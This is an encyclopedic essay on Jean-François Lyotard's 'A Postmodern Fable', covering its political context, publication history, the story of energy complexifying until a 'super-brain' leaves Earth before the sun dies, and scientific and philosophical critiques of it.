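# Jean-François Lyotard's "A Postmodern Fable": the death of the sun and the departure from Earth

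## The essay, its setting and the ideas it assumes

"A Postmodern Fable" ("Une fable postmoderne") is an essay by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), published in his collection *Moralités postmodernes* (1993) and translated into English in *Postmodern Fables* (1997). Lyotard tells a story in which energy on Earth forms itself into more and more complex systems, including human beings, until some descendant of those systems has to leave the planet before the sun dies. He surrounds the story with a commentary on what kind of story it is. Here "the fable" means the story alone and "the essay" means the whole text, because the commentary is often in tension with the story.

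The essay's first sentence, which Manghani quotes in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, is typical of its tone. Lyotard asks what a human and a human brain, "or rather the Brain and its Human", would look like as they left Earth for good. He immediately adds that the story does not tell.

### Lyotard and the grand narratives

Lyotard spent much of his early working life as a revolutionary. In 1954 he joined Socialisme ou Barbarie ("Socialism or Barbarism"), a small French far-left group that opposed Stalinism and bureaucracy as well as capitalism. In its journal he wrote about colonial Algeria and the war of independence there. He thought the country needed a socialist revolution. Algeria became independent in 1962 without one, and Lyotard concluded that the upheaval had ended in an opportunistic struggle for power. When the group split in 1964, he joined the faction Pouvoir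 Ouvrier ("Workers' Power"), which he left in 1966. By then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard*, he had stopped believing in Marxism as a theory of everything social and thought society was too complex for any master theory to describe.

*The Postmodern Condition* (1979), the book that made Lyotard famous, widened this loss of faith into a thesis about the age. It began as a report on the state of knowledge for the Council of Universities of Quebec. Its subject is legitimation, which means showing that a body of knowledge or an institution deserves its authority. Lyotard writes that science has always been in conflict with stories, because most of them turn out to be fables when judged by scientific tests. But scientists also claim to seek the truth, and not only useful regularities, so somebody has to justify the rules of science. Philosophers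 took on that job. When they did it with a story about the direction of history as a whole, Lyotard calls the story a grand narrative or metanarrative, and the science that relies on it "modern".

Lyotard uses "postmodern" to mean "incredulity toward metanarratives". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) reproduces, his examples of metanarratives include the dialectics of Spirit (Hegel's account of history as mind coming to know itself), the emancipation of the rational or working subject, and the creation of wealth.

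Lyotard does not lament the change. "Most people have lost the nostalgia for the lost narrative", he writes, in lines that *The Political Ethics of Jean-Fraçois Lyotard* (2025) quotes, and he denies that this reduces them to barbarity. In his view, they can find legitimacy in their own ways of talking and dealing with one another. He was less comfortable with what was replacing the lost narrative in practice. Research and teaching increasingly had to pass a test of performance, which was whether a piece of knowledge made some process more efficient.

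The philosopher Peter Caws doubts that the thesis was ever true of science. In *The Fading of the Postmodern*, an essay on the 1993 collection, he points out that hardly any working scientist of the last century or so thought that results needed backing from the dialectics of mind or the liberation of the subject. The exceptions, such as the Soviet agronomist Lysenko, were on the whole bad scientists. Caws suspects that Lyotard attributed his own disappointment with Marxism to a whole epoch. The connection with Marxism is hardly in dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces the general thesis to Lyotard's break with it. The argument about scientists is weaker, because Lyotard was writing for people who run universities, and a ministry that pays for physics may want a story about progress even if the physicists do not. Caws makes a stronger point when he asks what is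 new about the incredulity, since if it is only scepticism, it is at least as old as Socrates.

Readers who knew Lyotard for his 1979 thesis had reason to be surprised by the fable, a single story that runs from the first living cell to the end of the Earth and includes sex, language, the Industrial Revolution and liberal democracy. Ashley Woodward (2012), in *The End of Time*, reports that many readers have suspected Lyotard of producing another metanarrative without noticing. But Lyotard was aware of the resemblance. In the piece just before the essay in the book, he describes the tale as the one the world insists on telling itself "after the great narratives have obviously failed", and in the essay he gives reasons for distinguishing the fable from them.

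### Entropy, negentropy and open systems

The fable takes its conflict from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Suppose a battery-powered refrigerator stands in a kitchen whose walls let nothing in or out. With the motor off, the compartment slowly warms until the milk and the room have the same temperature. Nobody sees a lukewarm refrigerator go cold by itself while the kitchen heats up. This is because the molecules of milk and air have vastly more ways to share their energy that leave the temperature even than ways that leave one corner cold, so random jostling practically always evens out the temperature. Entropy measures this kind of disorder. It is higher when more microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, does not decrease.

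With the motor on, it might draw 20 joules from the battery and move 100 joules of heat out of a compartment at 275 kelvin (about 2 °C) into a kitchen at 295 kelvin (about 22 °C). The change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The compartment loses 100/275, or about 0.36 joules per kelvin. The kitchen receives the 100 joules plus the 20 from the battery, so it gains 120/295, or about 0.41 joules per kelvin. Order has grown inside the refrigerator, but disorder has grown by more outside it. Negentropy, or negative entropy, is this local build-up of order in a system that draws energy from outside itself. Such a system is called open. Woodward calls the opposite kind "closed", but physicists call it "isolated" and use "closed" for a system that exchanges energy but not matter.

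The kitchen as a whole is isolated, so the cold milk has an end date. When the battery runs flat, the best refrigerator in the world warms up with everything else, unless it can get to another battery. On Earth the sun does the battery's work. Plants feed on sunlight, animals feed on plants, and most of the fuel that cities burn is old sunlight too. Solar death, the end of the sun and with it of the Earth, therefore sets the fable's deadline. (Woodward describes the sun as a closed system. That is loose, because it pours energy into space, but the point he needs is only that nothing refuels it.)

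The fable adds an assumption to this physics that is not part of the second law. In Woodward's summary, a more complex system can exploit more of the energy around it and so preserve itself for longer. Lyotard calls the resulting growth complexification, in which systems acquire more differentiated parts and more ways to store and process information. This assumption drives the plot, but a reader can accept all the thermodynamics and still doubt it. The second law allows local order to increase but does not guarantee it, and bacteria have outlasted many creatures that were more complex.

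This vocabulary is useful to Lyotard because it applies to machines, organisms and states alike. Woodward connects it with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) and pictured humanity as "swimming upstream against a great torrent of disorganization". In the fable, a parliamentary democracy resists disorder much as a cell does, by taking in energy and reorganising itself.

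### The system and its critics

When Lyotard writes of "the system" without qualification, he means the liberal, capitalist and technological order of the late twentieth century. He calls its technical and economic growth, which continues without any human purpose, "development". In *Jean-François Lyotard, Moralités postmodernes*, a review of the French book, Plínio Walder Prado (1994) explains that, for Lyotard, the system draws on many sources of energy and absorbs every conflict or disorder. It also leaves a region of indeterminacy open to debate, research and competition so that more complex forms of organisation can appear there. On this view, liberal freedoms help the system work, because an order that fixes everyone's rank and opinions in advance leaves no way to discover what would work better.

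Lyotard argues the political side of this in "The Wall, the Gulf, the System" ("Mur, golfe, système"). The English edition groups its fifteen pieces under four headings, and this one comes directly before "A Postmodern Fable" under "System Fantasies". Caws dates it to late 1990, a year after the Berlin Wall opened and shortly before the Gulf War.

Lyotard looks back to the 1950s and 1960s, when he and his comrades in Socialisme ou Barbarie still worked for a revolution. He now calls Marx "the old hero". In a passage that Caws quotes in French, he writes that the regimes claiming to represent Marx could stage only bloody farces in his name. As these regimes collapse one after another, they clear the way for rebuilding on the Western model. Lyotard expects this to take years and to bring violent upheaval, but he sees nothing able to resist it. In his account, the Enlightenment's story of emancipation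 has prevailed over its rivals for the direction of human affairs.

This sounds like a grand narrative coming true, eleven years after Lyotard declared all such narratives unbelievable. But he does not draw the liberal moral. In *Jean-François Lyotard's Political Writings*, a review of a volume that contains an earlier version of the piece, Michael Peters (1994) reports Lyotard's view that neither a liberal nor a Marxist reading can account for a situation marked by both the fall of the Wall and the Gulf crisis. The agent of emancipation has changed and, in a phrase that Prado highlights, emancipation is from now on the system's own responsibility.

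Criticism therefore helps the system run better. A militant who denounced factory conditions in 1955 hoped to help bring down the order that produced them, but by 1990 a ministry or personnel department was likely to use the same complaint to find and fix a fault. In Peters's summary, critics end up supplying the means to make reform more efficient, which he calls "a kind of defensive praxis". Elsewhere in the collection, in lines that Prado quotes, Lyotard applies the idea to wars, famines and genocides. The public sees these as spectacles, with the message that they are bad, call for new rules and will pass, and even despair is treated as a disorder to correct.

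It is hard to say what would refute this argument. If a government acts on a criticism, Lyotard can say the system has absorbed it, and if the government ignores the criticism, the system is unharmed. The argument is most persuasive about the opposition he knew best, which hoped to replace the whole order, but it does little to show that one reform is no better than another. Lyotard also doesn't think the system absorbs everything. Peters quotes Lyotard's 1989 preface to his Algerian articles, where he maintains that "something of the intractable persists in the present system", though no longer where a militant of the 1950s would have looked for it. Whether this leaves him too comfortable with liberalism is still debated, and *Lyotard's Anti-Humanist Agonistics* (2025) discusses Eric Goodfield's recent criticism that it does.

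If no political rival can stop the system, only a physical limit remains, and Lyotard turns to the sun. He introduces the fable somewhat apologetically at the end of "The Wall, the Gulf, the System". He writes that he would like to imitate Voltaire, though he disclaims Voltaire's talent. His excuse is that physicists, biologists and economists give the tale some credit, informally and even timidly, as though it were a dream that the postmodern world has about itself and cannot admit to.

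### Versions and dates

Lyotard had been writing about the death of the sun since 1987, and he came back to it in several short pieces before the essay took its final form. One of them, "Mainmise" ("The Grip"), came out in the journal *Autres Temps* in spring 1990, according to the bibliographer Eddie Yeghiayan. The fable proper exists in these versions:

| Year | Title | Place of publication | Form |
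|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "The Wall, the Gulf, and the Sun: A Fable" | *Political Writings*, University of Minnesota Press | The political argument and the story in one piece, with the system as narrator |
| 1993 | "Une fable postmoderne" | *Moralités postmodernes*, Galilée, Paris | A separate essay, directly after "Mur, golfe, système" |
| 1994 | "A Postmodern Fable on Postmodernity, or: In the Megalopolis" | *Critical Architecture and Contemporary Culture*, Oxford University Press | The story with further remarks on its status and purpose |
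| 1997 | "A Postmodern Fable" | *Postmodern Fables*, University of Minnesota Press, pp. 83–101 | Georges Van Den Abbeele's translation of the French essay |

The first version differs most from the rest. As Woodward quotes it, the story begins with the words "The system said", so readers know from the start that the system is telling the story and that the story suits its interests. Lyotard split the essay in two for the French book, and the new opening, with its Brain and its Human, does not identify the narrator in this way. Readers of the English book have only the heading "System Fantasies" to remind them who is narrating. This may explain some of the confusion about whether Lyotard believed the story.

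Some of the dating is uncertain. Monoskop's *Jean-François Lyotard*, an online bibliography, dates the texts in *Political Writings* to 1956–1989. That cannot be right for this one, since the Gulf crisis began in August 1990, and Peters finds work in the volume from as late as 1992. Yeghiayan's list of Lyotard's publications for 1990 does not include the piece under any of its titles, but it may have appeared in a journal in 1991 or 1992. It is also unclear which of the two 1993 books came first, though the version with the system as narrator is the earlier text.

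The English title also loses a pun on *moralité*, which means both the moral at the end of a fable and a piece of morality. Caws notes that Lyotard opens the French book with a few lines in small type about the morals that readers will not find there. "Une fable postmoderne" has no moral. Where La Fontaine would have put one, Lyotard asks his readers to think the story over rather than believe it.

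## The story from the first cell to the departure from Earth

The fable begins at its end, with the sun about to explode, four and a half billion years after somebody first told the story. Lyotard then goes back to the start of life on Earth and works forward. Despite the general drift into disorder, a little energy now and then forms an organised system, and the plot is a series of these accidents. Lyotard calls this movement "contingent and discontinuous", as quoted in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*.

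Woodward paraphrases pages 85 to 90 of the English edition stage by stage. At each stage, a system finds a new way to take in energy or preserve its organisation, and the narrator counts this as progress.

### From molecules to language

About four billion years ago, molecules on Earth combined into living cells. Unlike a stone, which warms in the sun by day and cools at night, a cell keeps some of the energy it takes in and uses it to repair itself, so its organisation can outlast the particular molecules that make it up.

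Cells then begin to split into two nearly identical halves, a process Lyotard calls "scissiparity". When one cell dies, its organisation can now survive in its copies. But division alone produces little variety, so whatever kills one copy will probably kill the others.

Sexual reproduction combines two genetic codes at random, so the young differ from their parents and from one another, and some of them can live where their parents could not. In Woodward's summary, this makes the species more likely to survive and better at processing energy. The claim about energy is doubtful. A female who reproduces without males can produce all daughters, each able to bear young, so her line can grow up to twice as fast as one that reproduces sexually. Where sexual reproduction has an advantage, it seems to be protection against parasites and changing conditions.

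Human beings come next. Lyotard stresses how unlikely they were, as unlikely as a four-legged creature standing up on its hind paws. (That is more or less what happened, and it freed the hands for carrying and making things.)

Lyotard gives language two properties that change how the rest of the story works. It is recursive: speakers can recombine its elements endlessly and still make sense. "The deer is by the river" can go inside "Anna says the deer is by the river", which can go inside "Nobody believes Anna when she says the deer is by the river". Language is also self-referential, because people can use it to talk about what they have said. It can therefore "provide its own memory and critique" (p. 88, quoted in Manghani).

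With language, according to Lyotard, technique could "refer to itself, build on itself, and improve its performance". A weaverbird may build an excellent nest, but it cannot explain to another bird what was wrong with an earlier one. A potter whose pots crack can describe what she did, compare notes with a neighbour, decide that the clay was at fault and teach her apprentice a better recipe. A later potter can write down how to build a hotter kiln. Others can then use that kiln to smelt metal, and use metal tools to build a better kiln.

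By the story's own standards, language is a large gain because it lets people learn to use a new source of energy, such as coal, in an afternoon. Before language, a population that came across a new source mostly had to wait for a chance mutation to make use of it, and those without the mutation died in the meantime.

The plot also needs language for a reason Woodward doesn't mention. No animal leaves more young today because its descendants could survive without a sun billions of years from now, so natural selection alone could never prepare anything for the exodus. The story therefore needs creatures that can talk about an event that hasn't happened yet.

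### From the first farms to the exodus

In the fable, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions are improvements in how people live together. Farming villages could turn the sunlight on a whole field into food. Factory towns could also burn coal. Both changes gave communities more energy and a better chance of lasting.

Forms of society then compete as species do, and liberal democracy wins because its flexibility makes it best at finding and using energy. Prado describes this system as the outcome of human history, which is only the latest known stage of a process that occurs throughout the universe.

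This account is weak as biology. Selection works on large populations whose members copy themselves with small variations, but the world has only about two hundred states, and they don't copy themselves this way. In the story, the test of a system is how long it lasts, and no liberal democracy has existed long enough to match the pharaohs, who ruled Egypt for most of three thousand years.

Once democracy has won, only the death of the sun threatens progress, and development becomes preparation for leaving Earth. On page 91 Lyotard lists, "in a big lump", the research that serves this aim. The list includes astrophysics, astronautics, genetics, dietetics and medicine, but also monetary theory, ballistics, sports technology, linguistics and "potential literature", the French group Oulipo's name for writing under formal rules. Lyotard claims that all this work tests, remodels or replaces "the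 so-called human body", so that the brain can run on whatever energy is available in the cosmos.

Some of the odd items on Lyotard's list can be linked to the exodus with a little effort. Sports scientists measure how far a body can go before it fails, and Oulipo's writers treat language as something a procedure can generate. But Lyotard says the research serves the exodus "closely or from afar", which is so broad that it is hard to think of anything he would have to leave out. Woodward updates the list with nanotechnology, quantum computing, prosthetics and artificial life.

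The story's narrator looks back from the end and can pick out everything that turned out to help with leaving the solar system, including the work of an economist who studied interest rates in 1990 with no such aim. A historian might say in the same way that medieval spectacle makers prepared the way for the telescope. Woodward takes Lyotard to be making the stronger claim that the problem of the sun's death drives development. Hindsight can't establish this, because a future event can motivate only people who think about it, and very few of the people on Lyotard's list were thinking about the death of the sun.

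The last stage is the departure itself, which the narrator does not describe.

### Energy, and the Brain and its Human

Humans arrive late in this story and may not reach its end, so Lyotard makes energy the hero but gives it no heroic qualities. Energy has no knowledge or desires and "obeys blind, local laws and chance". The human species is "an episode in the conflict between differentiation and entropy", a phrase Prado quotes in French. Prado adds that, from this distance, even wars and famines are only effects and conditions of growing complexity.

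Energy is a slightly odd hero. Physicists hold that its total amount stays the same, so it needs no rescue from the sun's death. Only its organised forms can perish, which makes an organised system the better candidate. This may be why Woodward's article names energy as the hero in one place and "the negentropic system" in another. In the abstract of a chapter version, Woodward gives the part to "inhuman, negentropic processes".

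This also explains why Lyotard corrects "a Human and his/her Brain" to "the Brain and its Human" in the essay's first sentence. People usually think of a brain as something a person has. In the fable, the brain matters most because it is the most complex piece of matter anyone knows of, and the human currently carries and feeds it. A sturdier carrier would do as well. In principle, the brain would also lose its leading role if something more complex appeared.

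The wording of the English sentence has led to at least one misreading. In an appendix, Manghani discusses the translation with a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and they agree that the change from "his/her" to "its" leaves room for a nonhuman intelligence. But the French, which Manghani also prints, is "l'Humain et son Cerveau, ou plutôt le Cerveau et son Humain", with the same possessive, *son*, both times. The translator introduced the change of pronoun, and Lyotard makes his point entirely through the word order.

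Lyotard comes closest to describing the traveller when he calls it "a kind of super-brain". According to Woodward, Lyotard thinks we have no right to assume that the traveller will be human, or even alive in any sense we would recognise. The only standard in the plot is whether complex organisation survives, which leaves open whether the traveller has a face, a memory of Earth or any feelings about leaving it.

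### When the sun will die

Lyotard's date for the sun's death is roughly right, but he is wrong that the sun will explode. Woodward notes that Lyotard always gives 4.5 billion years, while astronomers now say about 5 billion. A nova, strictly speaking, is an outburst on a white dwarf (the small, dense remnant of a star) that has drawn gas from a companion star, and the sun has no companion. The sun also can't collapse and become a supernova, because that takes a star with at least eight times its mass.

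In about five billion years the sun will run out of hydrogen in its core, and its outer layers will slowly swell until it is a red giant. Woodward relies on a 2008 calculation by the astronomers Klaus-Peter Schröder and Robert Connon Smith, who found that the sun will be largest about 7.6 billion years from now, at some 250 times its present width. By then it will have lost about a third of its mass. Its weaker gravity will let the planets drift outwards, and some astronomers had thought the Earth might escape as a result, but Schröder and Smith found that tidal drag would pull it back in. A planet that started 15 per cent further out would survive.

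Life on Earth will be in danger long before that. The sun grows about 10 per cent brighter every billion years, and by most estimates the oceans and complex life will last another one to two billion years.

The loss of habitability changes the plot more than the missing nova does. In *The Fading of the Postmodern*, Caws estimates that life on Earth will last about ten billion years and is halfway through. If it has only one billion years left after four, it is four-fifths of the way through. The emergency also becomes gradual, because the heat builds up over hundreds of millions of years and there is no one moment when the Brain has to be on board.

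A slow emergency also gives people a reason to stay. Woodward mentions a 2001 proposal by Donald Korycansky, Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams to widen the Earth's orbit by repeatedly steering an asteroid past it. Schröder and Smith prefer this to building "life rafts", because it would help the whole biosphere, while rafts could carry only a small fraction of humanity and would cause bitter political trouble. That trouble is absent from the fable, which is about the survival of complexity and doesn't need to specify who gets to leave. Moving the Earth or leaving it would bring only temporary relief if, as the philosopher Ray Brassier argues, even leaving the sun just postpones the end.

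Caws thinks the subject needs a sense of proportion. He describes a trembling listener who asks after a cosmology lecture whether the Earth will really burn up in five million years, hears that it is five billion, and says "Thank God!" Caws also points out that informed people fifty years ago predicted the present badly, and he questions the value of guesses about billions of years. Such guesses can be quite reliable for the sun, because a star is simple compared with a society, but they are almost useless for the passengers. Caws means this as a criticism, but it is also a good reason for Lyotard to give a date for the departure without describing what departs.

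### Does evolution favour complexity?

In *Viroid Life* (1997), the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson raised three scientific objections to this kind of story. He aimed them at transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond the human condition. Woodward applies the objections to the fable.

One objection is that human evolution was a fluke. Ansell Pearson cites the geophysicist Stuart Ross Taylor, who argued that humans would probably never have evolved in their present form if the asteroid thought to have killed the dinosaurs had missed. This counts against the view that the universe was bound to produce us. It does little to weaken Lyotard's fable, in which the hero is subject to chance and humans are a very unlikely result.

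Ansell Pearson's objection about selection is more serious. He argues that the idea of an "arrow of complexity" in evolution goes back to Lamarck, before Darwin, and that modern biology does not support it. In many environments simple organisms do better than complex ones. The environment also keeps changing, so there is no fixed target for a species to approach.

The existence of complex creatures is not enough to defend the fable, because they could have appeared even if complexity gave them no advantage, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued. Suppose that every descendant of a very simple cell is as likely to be a little simpler than its parent as a little more complex, but nothing simpler than a working cell survives. After enough generations, a few descendants will be very complex and most life will still be bacteria, roughly as it is today.

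So the fable's sequence of events can stand, but its explanation for them fails. If complexity didn't win by being better at using energy, we can't extend the trend to predict that liberal democracy will beat its rivals or that something will leave Earth, and those stages would need their own arguments. Lyotard could find one in language, since people who plan can build complex things on purpose, but then the second half of the story would depend on what people decide to do and would no longer follow from the first.

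Ansell Pearson's remaining objection comes from the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who wrote *Order Out of Chaos* with the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. Prigogine studied dissipative structures, patterns that last only while energy flows through them. If a cook gently heats a thin layer of oil from below, the oil can organise itself into a honeycomb of circulating cells, which carry heat upwards faster than still oil would. The order in the pan therefore helps to produce entropy. On this view, Woodward calls entropy and negentropy "partners in crime".

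Ordered systems, including living things, add to entropy overall, so the fable doesn't work as a fight between order and entropy. The sun's death is still a deadline, because these systems last only as long as their energy supply. The hexagonal convection cells in a heated pan of liquid likewise disappear when the heat is turned off.

### Manghani's literal reading

Sunil Manghani, whose article cites work as late as January 2025, fills in the ending that Lyotard left blank. Manghani admits to reading the fable "too literally" and says this is partly deliberate. He points out that the French essay came out in 1993, the year in which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the "singularity", a point where technological growth becomes uncontrollable. (He also lists a German translation of the fable published in Zurich in 1992, a year before the French collection.)

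His first candidate for the traveller comes from *Novacene* (2019) by James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis. Lovelock expected artificial intelligence to give rise to "electronic life", a new species that designs and builds itself. He took AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign that this had begun. Signals travel about a million times faster in copper wire than in nerves, so a day's flight to Australia might feel to such beings like more than 2,700 years. Lovelock also thought they would not need language, because they could communicate almost instantly by something like telepathy.

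On this reading, the Brain may leave billions of years early and abandon the humans along with the plants. That fits Lyotard's plot rather well. Electronic life would be one more stage in the series, and like every earlier stage it would need energy.

Manghani's other source, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), fits less well. Tegmark proposes that the physical world is a mathematical structure, not merely something mathematics describes. Its smallest parts have no properties except their relations to one another. Time is one of its dimensions, and a person is a braid of particles running through it from birth to death. Manghani concludes that the Brain might "leave" only in the sense that it no longer needs notions like Earth and sun.

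But if everything that ever happens already exists in a fixed structure, then the braid that ends in the red giant exists there too, and it still ends there. The proposal removes the suspense from Lyotard's story because the outcome is already fixed, but it doesn't save anyone from the death of the sun.

Manghani also argues that Lyotard expected too much of language. The fable treats language as endlessly productive, but Manghani says it may be a closed system that computers can calculate. He says that recent language models learn from more than 300 terabytes of text, which would take a person three million lifetimes to read. (Three million is much too high, since it allows only 100 megabytes per lifetime, or fewer than 200 novels, but nobody could read all the text.) He also points to Jonathan Basile's online *Library of Babel*, where a visitor can look up any possible page of 3,200 characters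 and find it "already" there.

The library proves less than he suggests. The number of its possible pages has about 4,680 digits, while the number of particles in the visible universe, on the figure Manghani cites, has 71, so no computer will ever work through all the pages. Basile's program calculates a page when a visitor asks for it, and the visitor still has to know what to ask for. In any case, Lyotard's argument in the fable depends on people being able to examine and correct what they have said and done, not on there being infinitely many sentences.

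The language models are a better example, but they seem to support Lyotard. Engineers built them by training machines on the written record of what people have said, including about machines. This is very close to Lyotard's description on page 88 of how technique begins to build on itself with the help of a language that keeps its own memory.

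## Why Lyotard calls it a fable and not a prediction

Lyotard belittles the story before he tells it. When he introduces it at the end of "The Wall, the Gulf, the System", he says he lacks Voltaire's talent and admits that the story is naive, even puerile. As *The Fading of the Postmodern* explains, the story describes the world without examining its own descriptions, so it isn't critical in the way his readers would expect. His excuse for telling it is that scientists take an informal interest in it, but he notes in "Oikos", another piece from these years, that when asked, they call it no more than a hypothesis.

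The essay ends, in the published translation quoted by Manghani, with the line "this fable asks not that it be believed, only that we reflect on it". An astronomer who predicted that the sun would explode in 4.5 billion years would be wrong, but the error matters little to Lyotard's fable because he isn't asking anyone to rely on the date. In lines that Prado quotes from pages 93 and 94 of the French book, Lyotard writes that the story's only worth is its fidelity to the postmodern feeling, melancholy, by which he means the distress of thought that no longer has a purpose to serve. A reader could still object that the melancholy is Lyotard's own rather than the age's.

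### How the fable differs from a grand narrative

Lyotard makes his case on pages 98 and 99 of the English edition, and Woodward sets it out as five points. All five depend on what Lyotard calls historicity, the modern sense of time. In a story with historicity, somebody has lost an original wholeness, suffers without it and will recover it at the end. Lyotard traces this pattern to Paul and Augustine and finds it again in the Enlightenment, with Humanity in place of the soul and ignorance in place of sin.

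Lyotard points out that the fable is materialist throughout. In it, human beings are complicated material systems, consciousness is an effect of language, and language is also a material system. Augustine's history, by contrast, is about souls and what God intends for them. Materialism distinguishes the fable more clearly from the histories of Augustine and Hegel than from that of Marx, who was also a materialist. But the matter in Marx's history is largely tools, factories and people at work, so human labour is still at its centre.

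The fable also has a different kind of time. In the *Confessions*, Augustine describes reciting a psalm he knows by heart, remembering the verses he has sung and expecting the ones to come, so that past and future are both present to him. A Christian at Easter does something similar with the whole of history, remembering a death and waiting for a return. Lyotard's fable has only diachrony, or plain succession, which people measure by dividing up regular physical movements such as the Earth's orbit. For most of the story nobody exists who could remember or expect anything, since that takes language. Its time, he says in a later version, "no longer has a human shape". This description fits the events better than the telling, because the narrator starts from the end and calls the stages progress.

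The fable's end also doesn't restore a lost beginning. The Bible opens with a tree of life in a garden, and the tree returns in its last chapter. Friedrich Engels gave Marxism a similar shape in *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884). He closed the book by quoting the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan, who expected a revival, in a higher form, of the liberty and equality of the ancient clans. Lyotard's fable begins with molecules, which are not a condition anyone hopes to recover. He calls its end "the effect of a 'cybernetic loop' regulated toward growth". A thermostat is a cybernetic loop that brings a room back to a chosen temperature. A loop regulated towards growth is more like a savings account that earns compound interest and has no target balance.

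Lyotard also denies that the future in the fable is an object of hope. A Christian hopes to be present at the resurrection, and a communist in 1955 who expected to die before the revolution could still hope that her grandchildren would live in a just society. In the fable, humanity gives way to something more complex, which may not care about anything that people care about. This is the weakest of the five points, because some people do hope that successors they will never meet will do well.

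Woodward thinks the most important difference is that the fable's hero is energy and not a subject, which can know and want things. Marx's working class has to understand its situation before it can change it, whereas energy has nothing to understand and gains nothing by winning.

According to Prado, Lyotard even has the fable explain why grand narratives appeared and disappeared. In the fable, the belief that history has a final goal is one more all too human effect of the process that makes energy more complex. This helps him less than it seems to, because grand narratives also explained away their rivals. For example, Marxists explained religion as a product of class society, and theologians attributed unbelief to sin.

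Lyotard had been more careful about emancipation in "The Grip". There, by Woodward's account, the story grows out of the wish for emancipation but goes past the point where the word makes sense. A doctor who cures a child's infection, for example, frees her from an illness. Later doctors might free people from failing organs, then from ageing and finally from having a body at all. Each step looks like a continuation of the one before, but eventually the human beings whom development was meant to free no longer exist.

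Lyotard also writes in "The Grip" that, in his darker moments, he imagines the whole human project of emancipation is only an effect of the struggle between negentropy and entropy. "The Grip" is more convincing than the flat denial in the later essay because it explains why people would work on something that might abolish them. They believe, correctly for a long time, that they are making somebody's life better.

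### A rumour and a strong opponent

In the "Megalopolis" version of 1994, which Woodward summarises, Lyotard says the story circulates as a rumour. Nobody takes responsibility for a rumour, and people pass it on without quite believing it.

He also calls the story metaphysics, because no evidence can verify it and it takes its own terms for granted. Older metaphysics was often founded on the subject and this one is founded on energy, but Lyotard maintains that there is no more evidence that energy exists than that a subject does. Electricity meters measure energy, although the physicist Richard Feynman told his students in the early 1960s that physicists don't know what energy is, only how to calculate a number that stays the same whatever happens. Lyotard's remark is fair if "energy" means the hero of a story that leads towards complexity, which meters don't measure.

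Lyotard describes his use of the story as a strategy. He presents his opponent, the system, as strong as possible in order to find the strongest possible resistance to it. He does this by granting it the claim that its development continues the history of the universe. A critic who can find grounds for resisting the system despite that claim will not have to worry about weaker ones.

Lyotard doesn't correct the fable's science because he is concerned with the values people would accept along with the story. Woodward compares this to Lyotard's treatment of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson. Most historians answered Faurisson with evidence, but Lyotard thought that proving the event had happened did not capture how great a wrong it was. In "Oikos", he warns that if efficiency is the only standard, the entire Third World might count as a badly performing system that could be eliminated,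 and better astronomy would not address that problem. Woodward adds that people who want to draw values from the cosmos can always update their science after a refutation.

The conclusion about the Third World depends on the mistaken biological claim that natural selection favoured liberal democracy. Correcting that mistake won't settle what people owe one another, but it removes one justification for a wrong answer.

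### Fabulation and the word "postmodern"

Lyotard's strategy gives him a reason to study the system's story, but it doesn't explain why he should write one himself. He explains that through "fabulation", the making-up of stories. Anna Longo's *The Inhuman, All Too Human* quotes a sentence from pages 94 and 95 in which he writes that fabulation requires "a kind of spatiotemporal and material emptiness", where the energy of language is not directly tied to "making, knowing, and know-how". A foreman's instructions and a laboratory report use language for those purposes, while making up a story takes time and a place that are not reserved for anything else.

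The idea matters to Lyotard because a story with no practical use doesn't meet the system's test of performance and isn't meant to. Prado connects the idea with childhood. He thinks the book's title appeals to the child in the reader, who is still ready to listen to fables.

The emptiness may not last long once the fable is published. Prado also describes the book's opening piece, in which a lecturer called Marie flies between conferences, selling her singularity on the cultural market to people who collect singular voices. Lyotard published his own tale several times, and he clearly knew that a story about the system can be sold within it. Fabulation is better seen as a pause in the work of language than as a place outside the market.

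Lyotard concedes that the fable is "neither recent nor original", but he insists that it is postmodern. In a passage that Caws quotes in French, he explains that "postmodern" doesn't mean recent. It describes the condition of writing, in a broad sense that includes thought and action, after it has caught the contagion of modernity and tried to cure itself. Lyotard doesn't claim that the cure worked, and the fable still has some symptoms of modernity, such as a single plot for everything and a rescue at the end.

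Caws objects that this stretches the word "modern." In 1979, Lyotard called a narrative modern because it legitimated science, but if modernity begins with Paul and Augustine, there was hardly any science for its story to legitimate. Caws is right that the meaning has changed. In the earlier book Lyotard was concerned with how institutions justify knowledge, and in the essay with how people expect time to end. The newer meaning suits a story about the sun better, but the change also means that the 1979 thesis can't settle whether the fable is a grand narrative.

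### The same story told in earnest

Some people do tell this kind of story and want others to believe it. Charles Jencks, the architecture critic and best-known theorist of postmodern building, did so in the 1996 edition of *What Is Post-Modernism?*, as Woodward recounts. Jencks agreed that religion and the Enlightenment had lost much of their credibility but argued, against Lyotard, that the history of the universe could replace them. In his account, matter organises itself into stars and planets, then into living things, and given enough time it "must produce culture". He hoped this story could "orient a global civilization".

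Jencks even located laws of justice and aesthetics in the initial conditions of the universe, which Woodward finds hard to take seriously. Woodward's more important objection is moral. Jencks knows about the mass extinctions but asks his readers not to let nature's nasty part distract them from the songs of birds and dolphins. Woodward compares this with Hegel, who justified the evils of history by what they led to. Lyotard was not parodying Jencks, however, since he published his first essays on the death of the sun in 1987, and the second edition of Jencks's book, from the same year, does not contain the chapter.

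The extropians, a branch of the transhumanist movement, based a set of values on the physics that the fable describes. They wanted to use technology to increase "extropy", the opposite of entropy, and took their name from it. The philosopher Max More included "an open-ended lifespan" in their statement of principles. Woodward suggests that Lyotard may have picked up such ideas in California, where he taught at Irvine and San Diego in the 1980s. That is possible, but Ed Regis's satirical *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, which Woodward cites as a landmark of the movement, came out in 1990, three years after Lyotard had begun writing about the sun.

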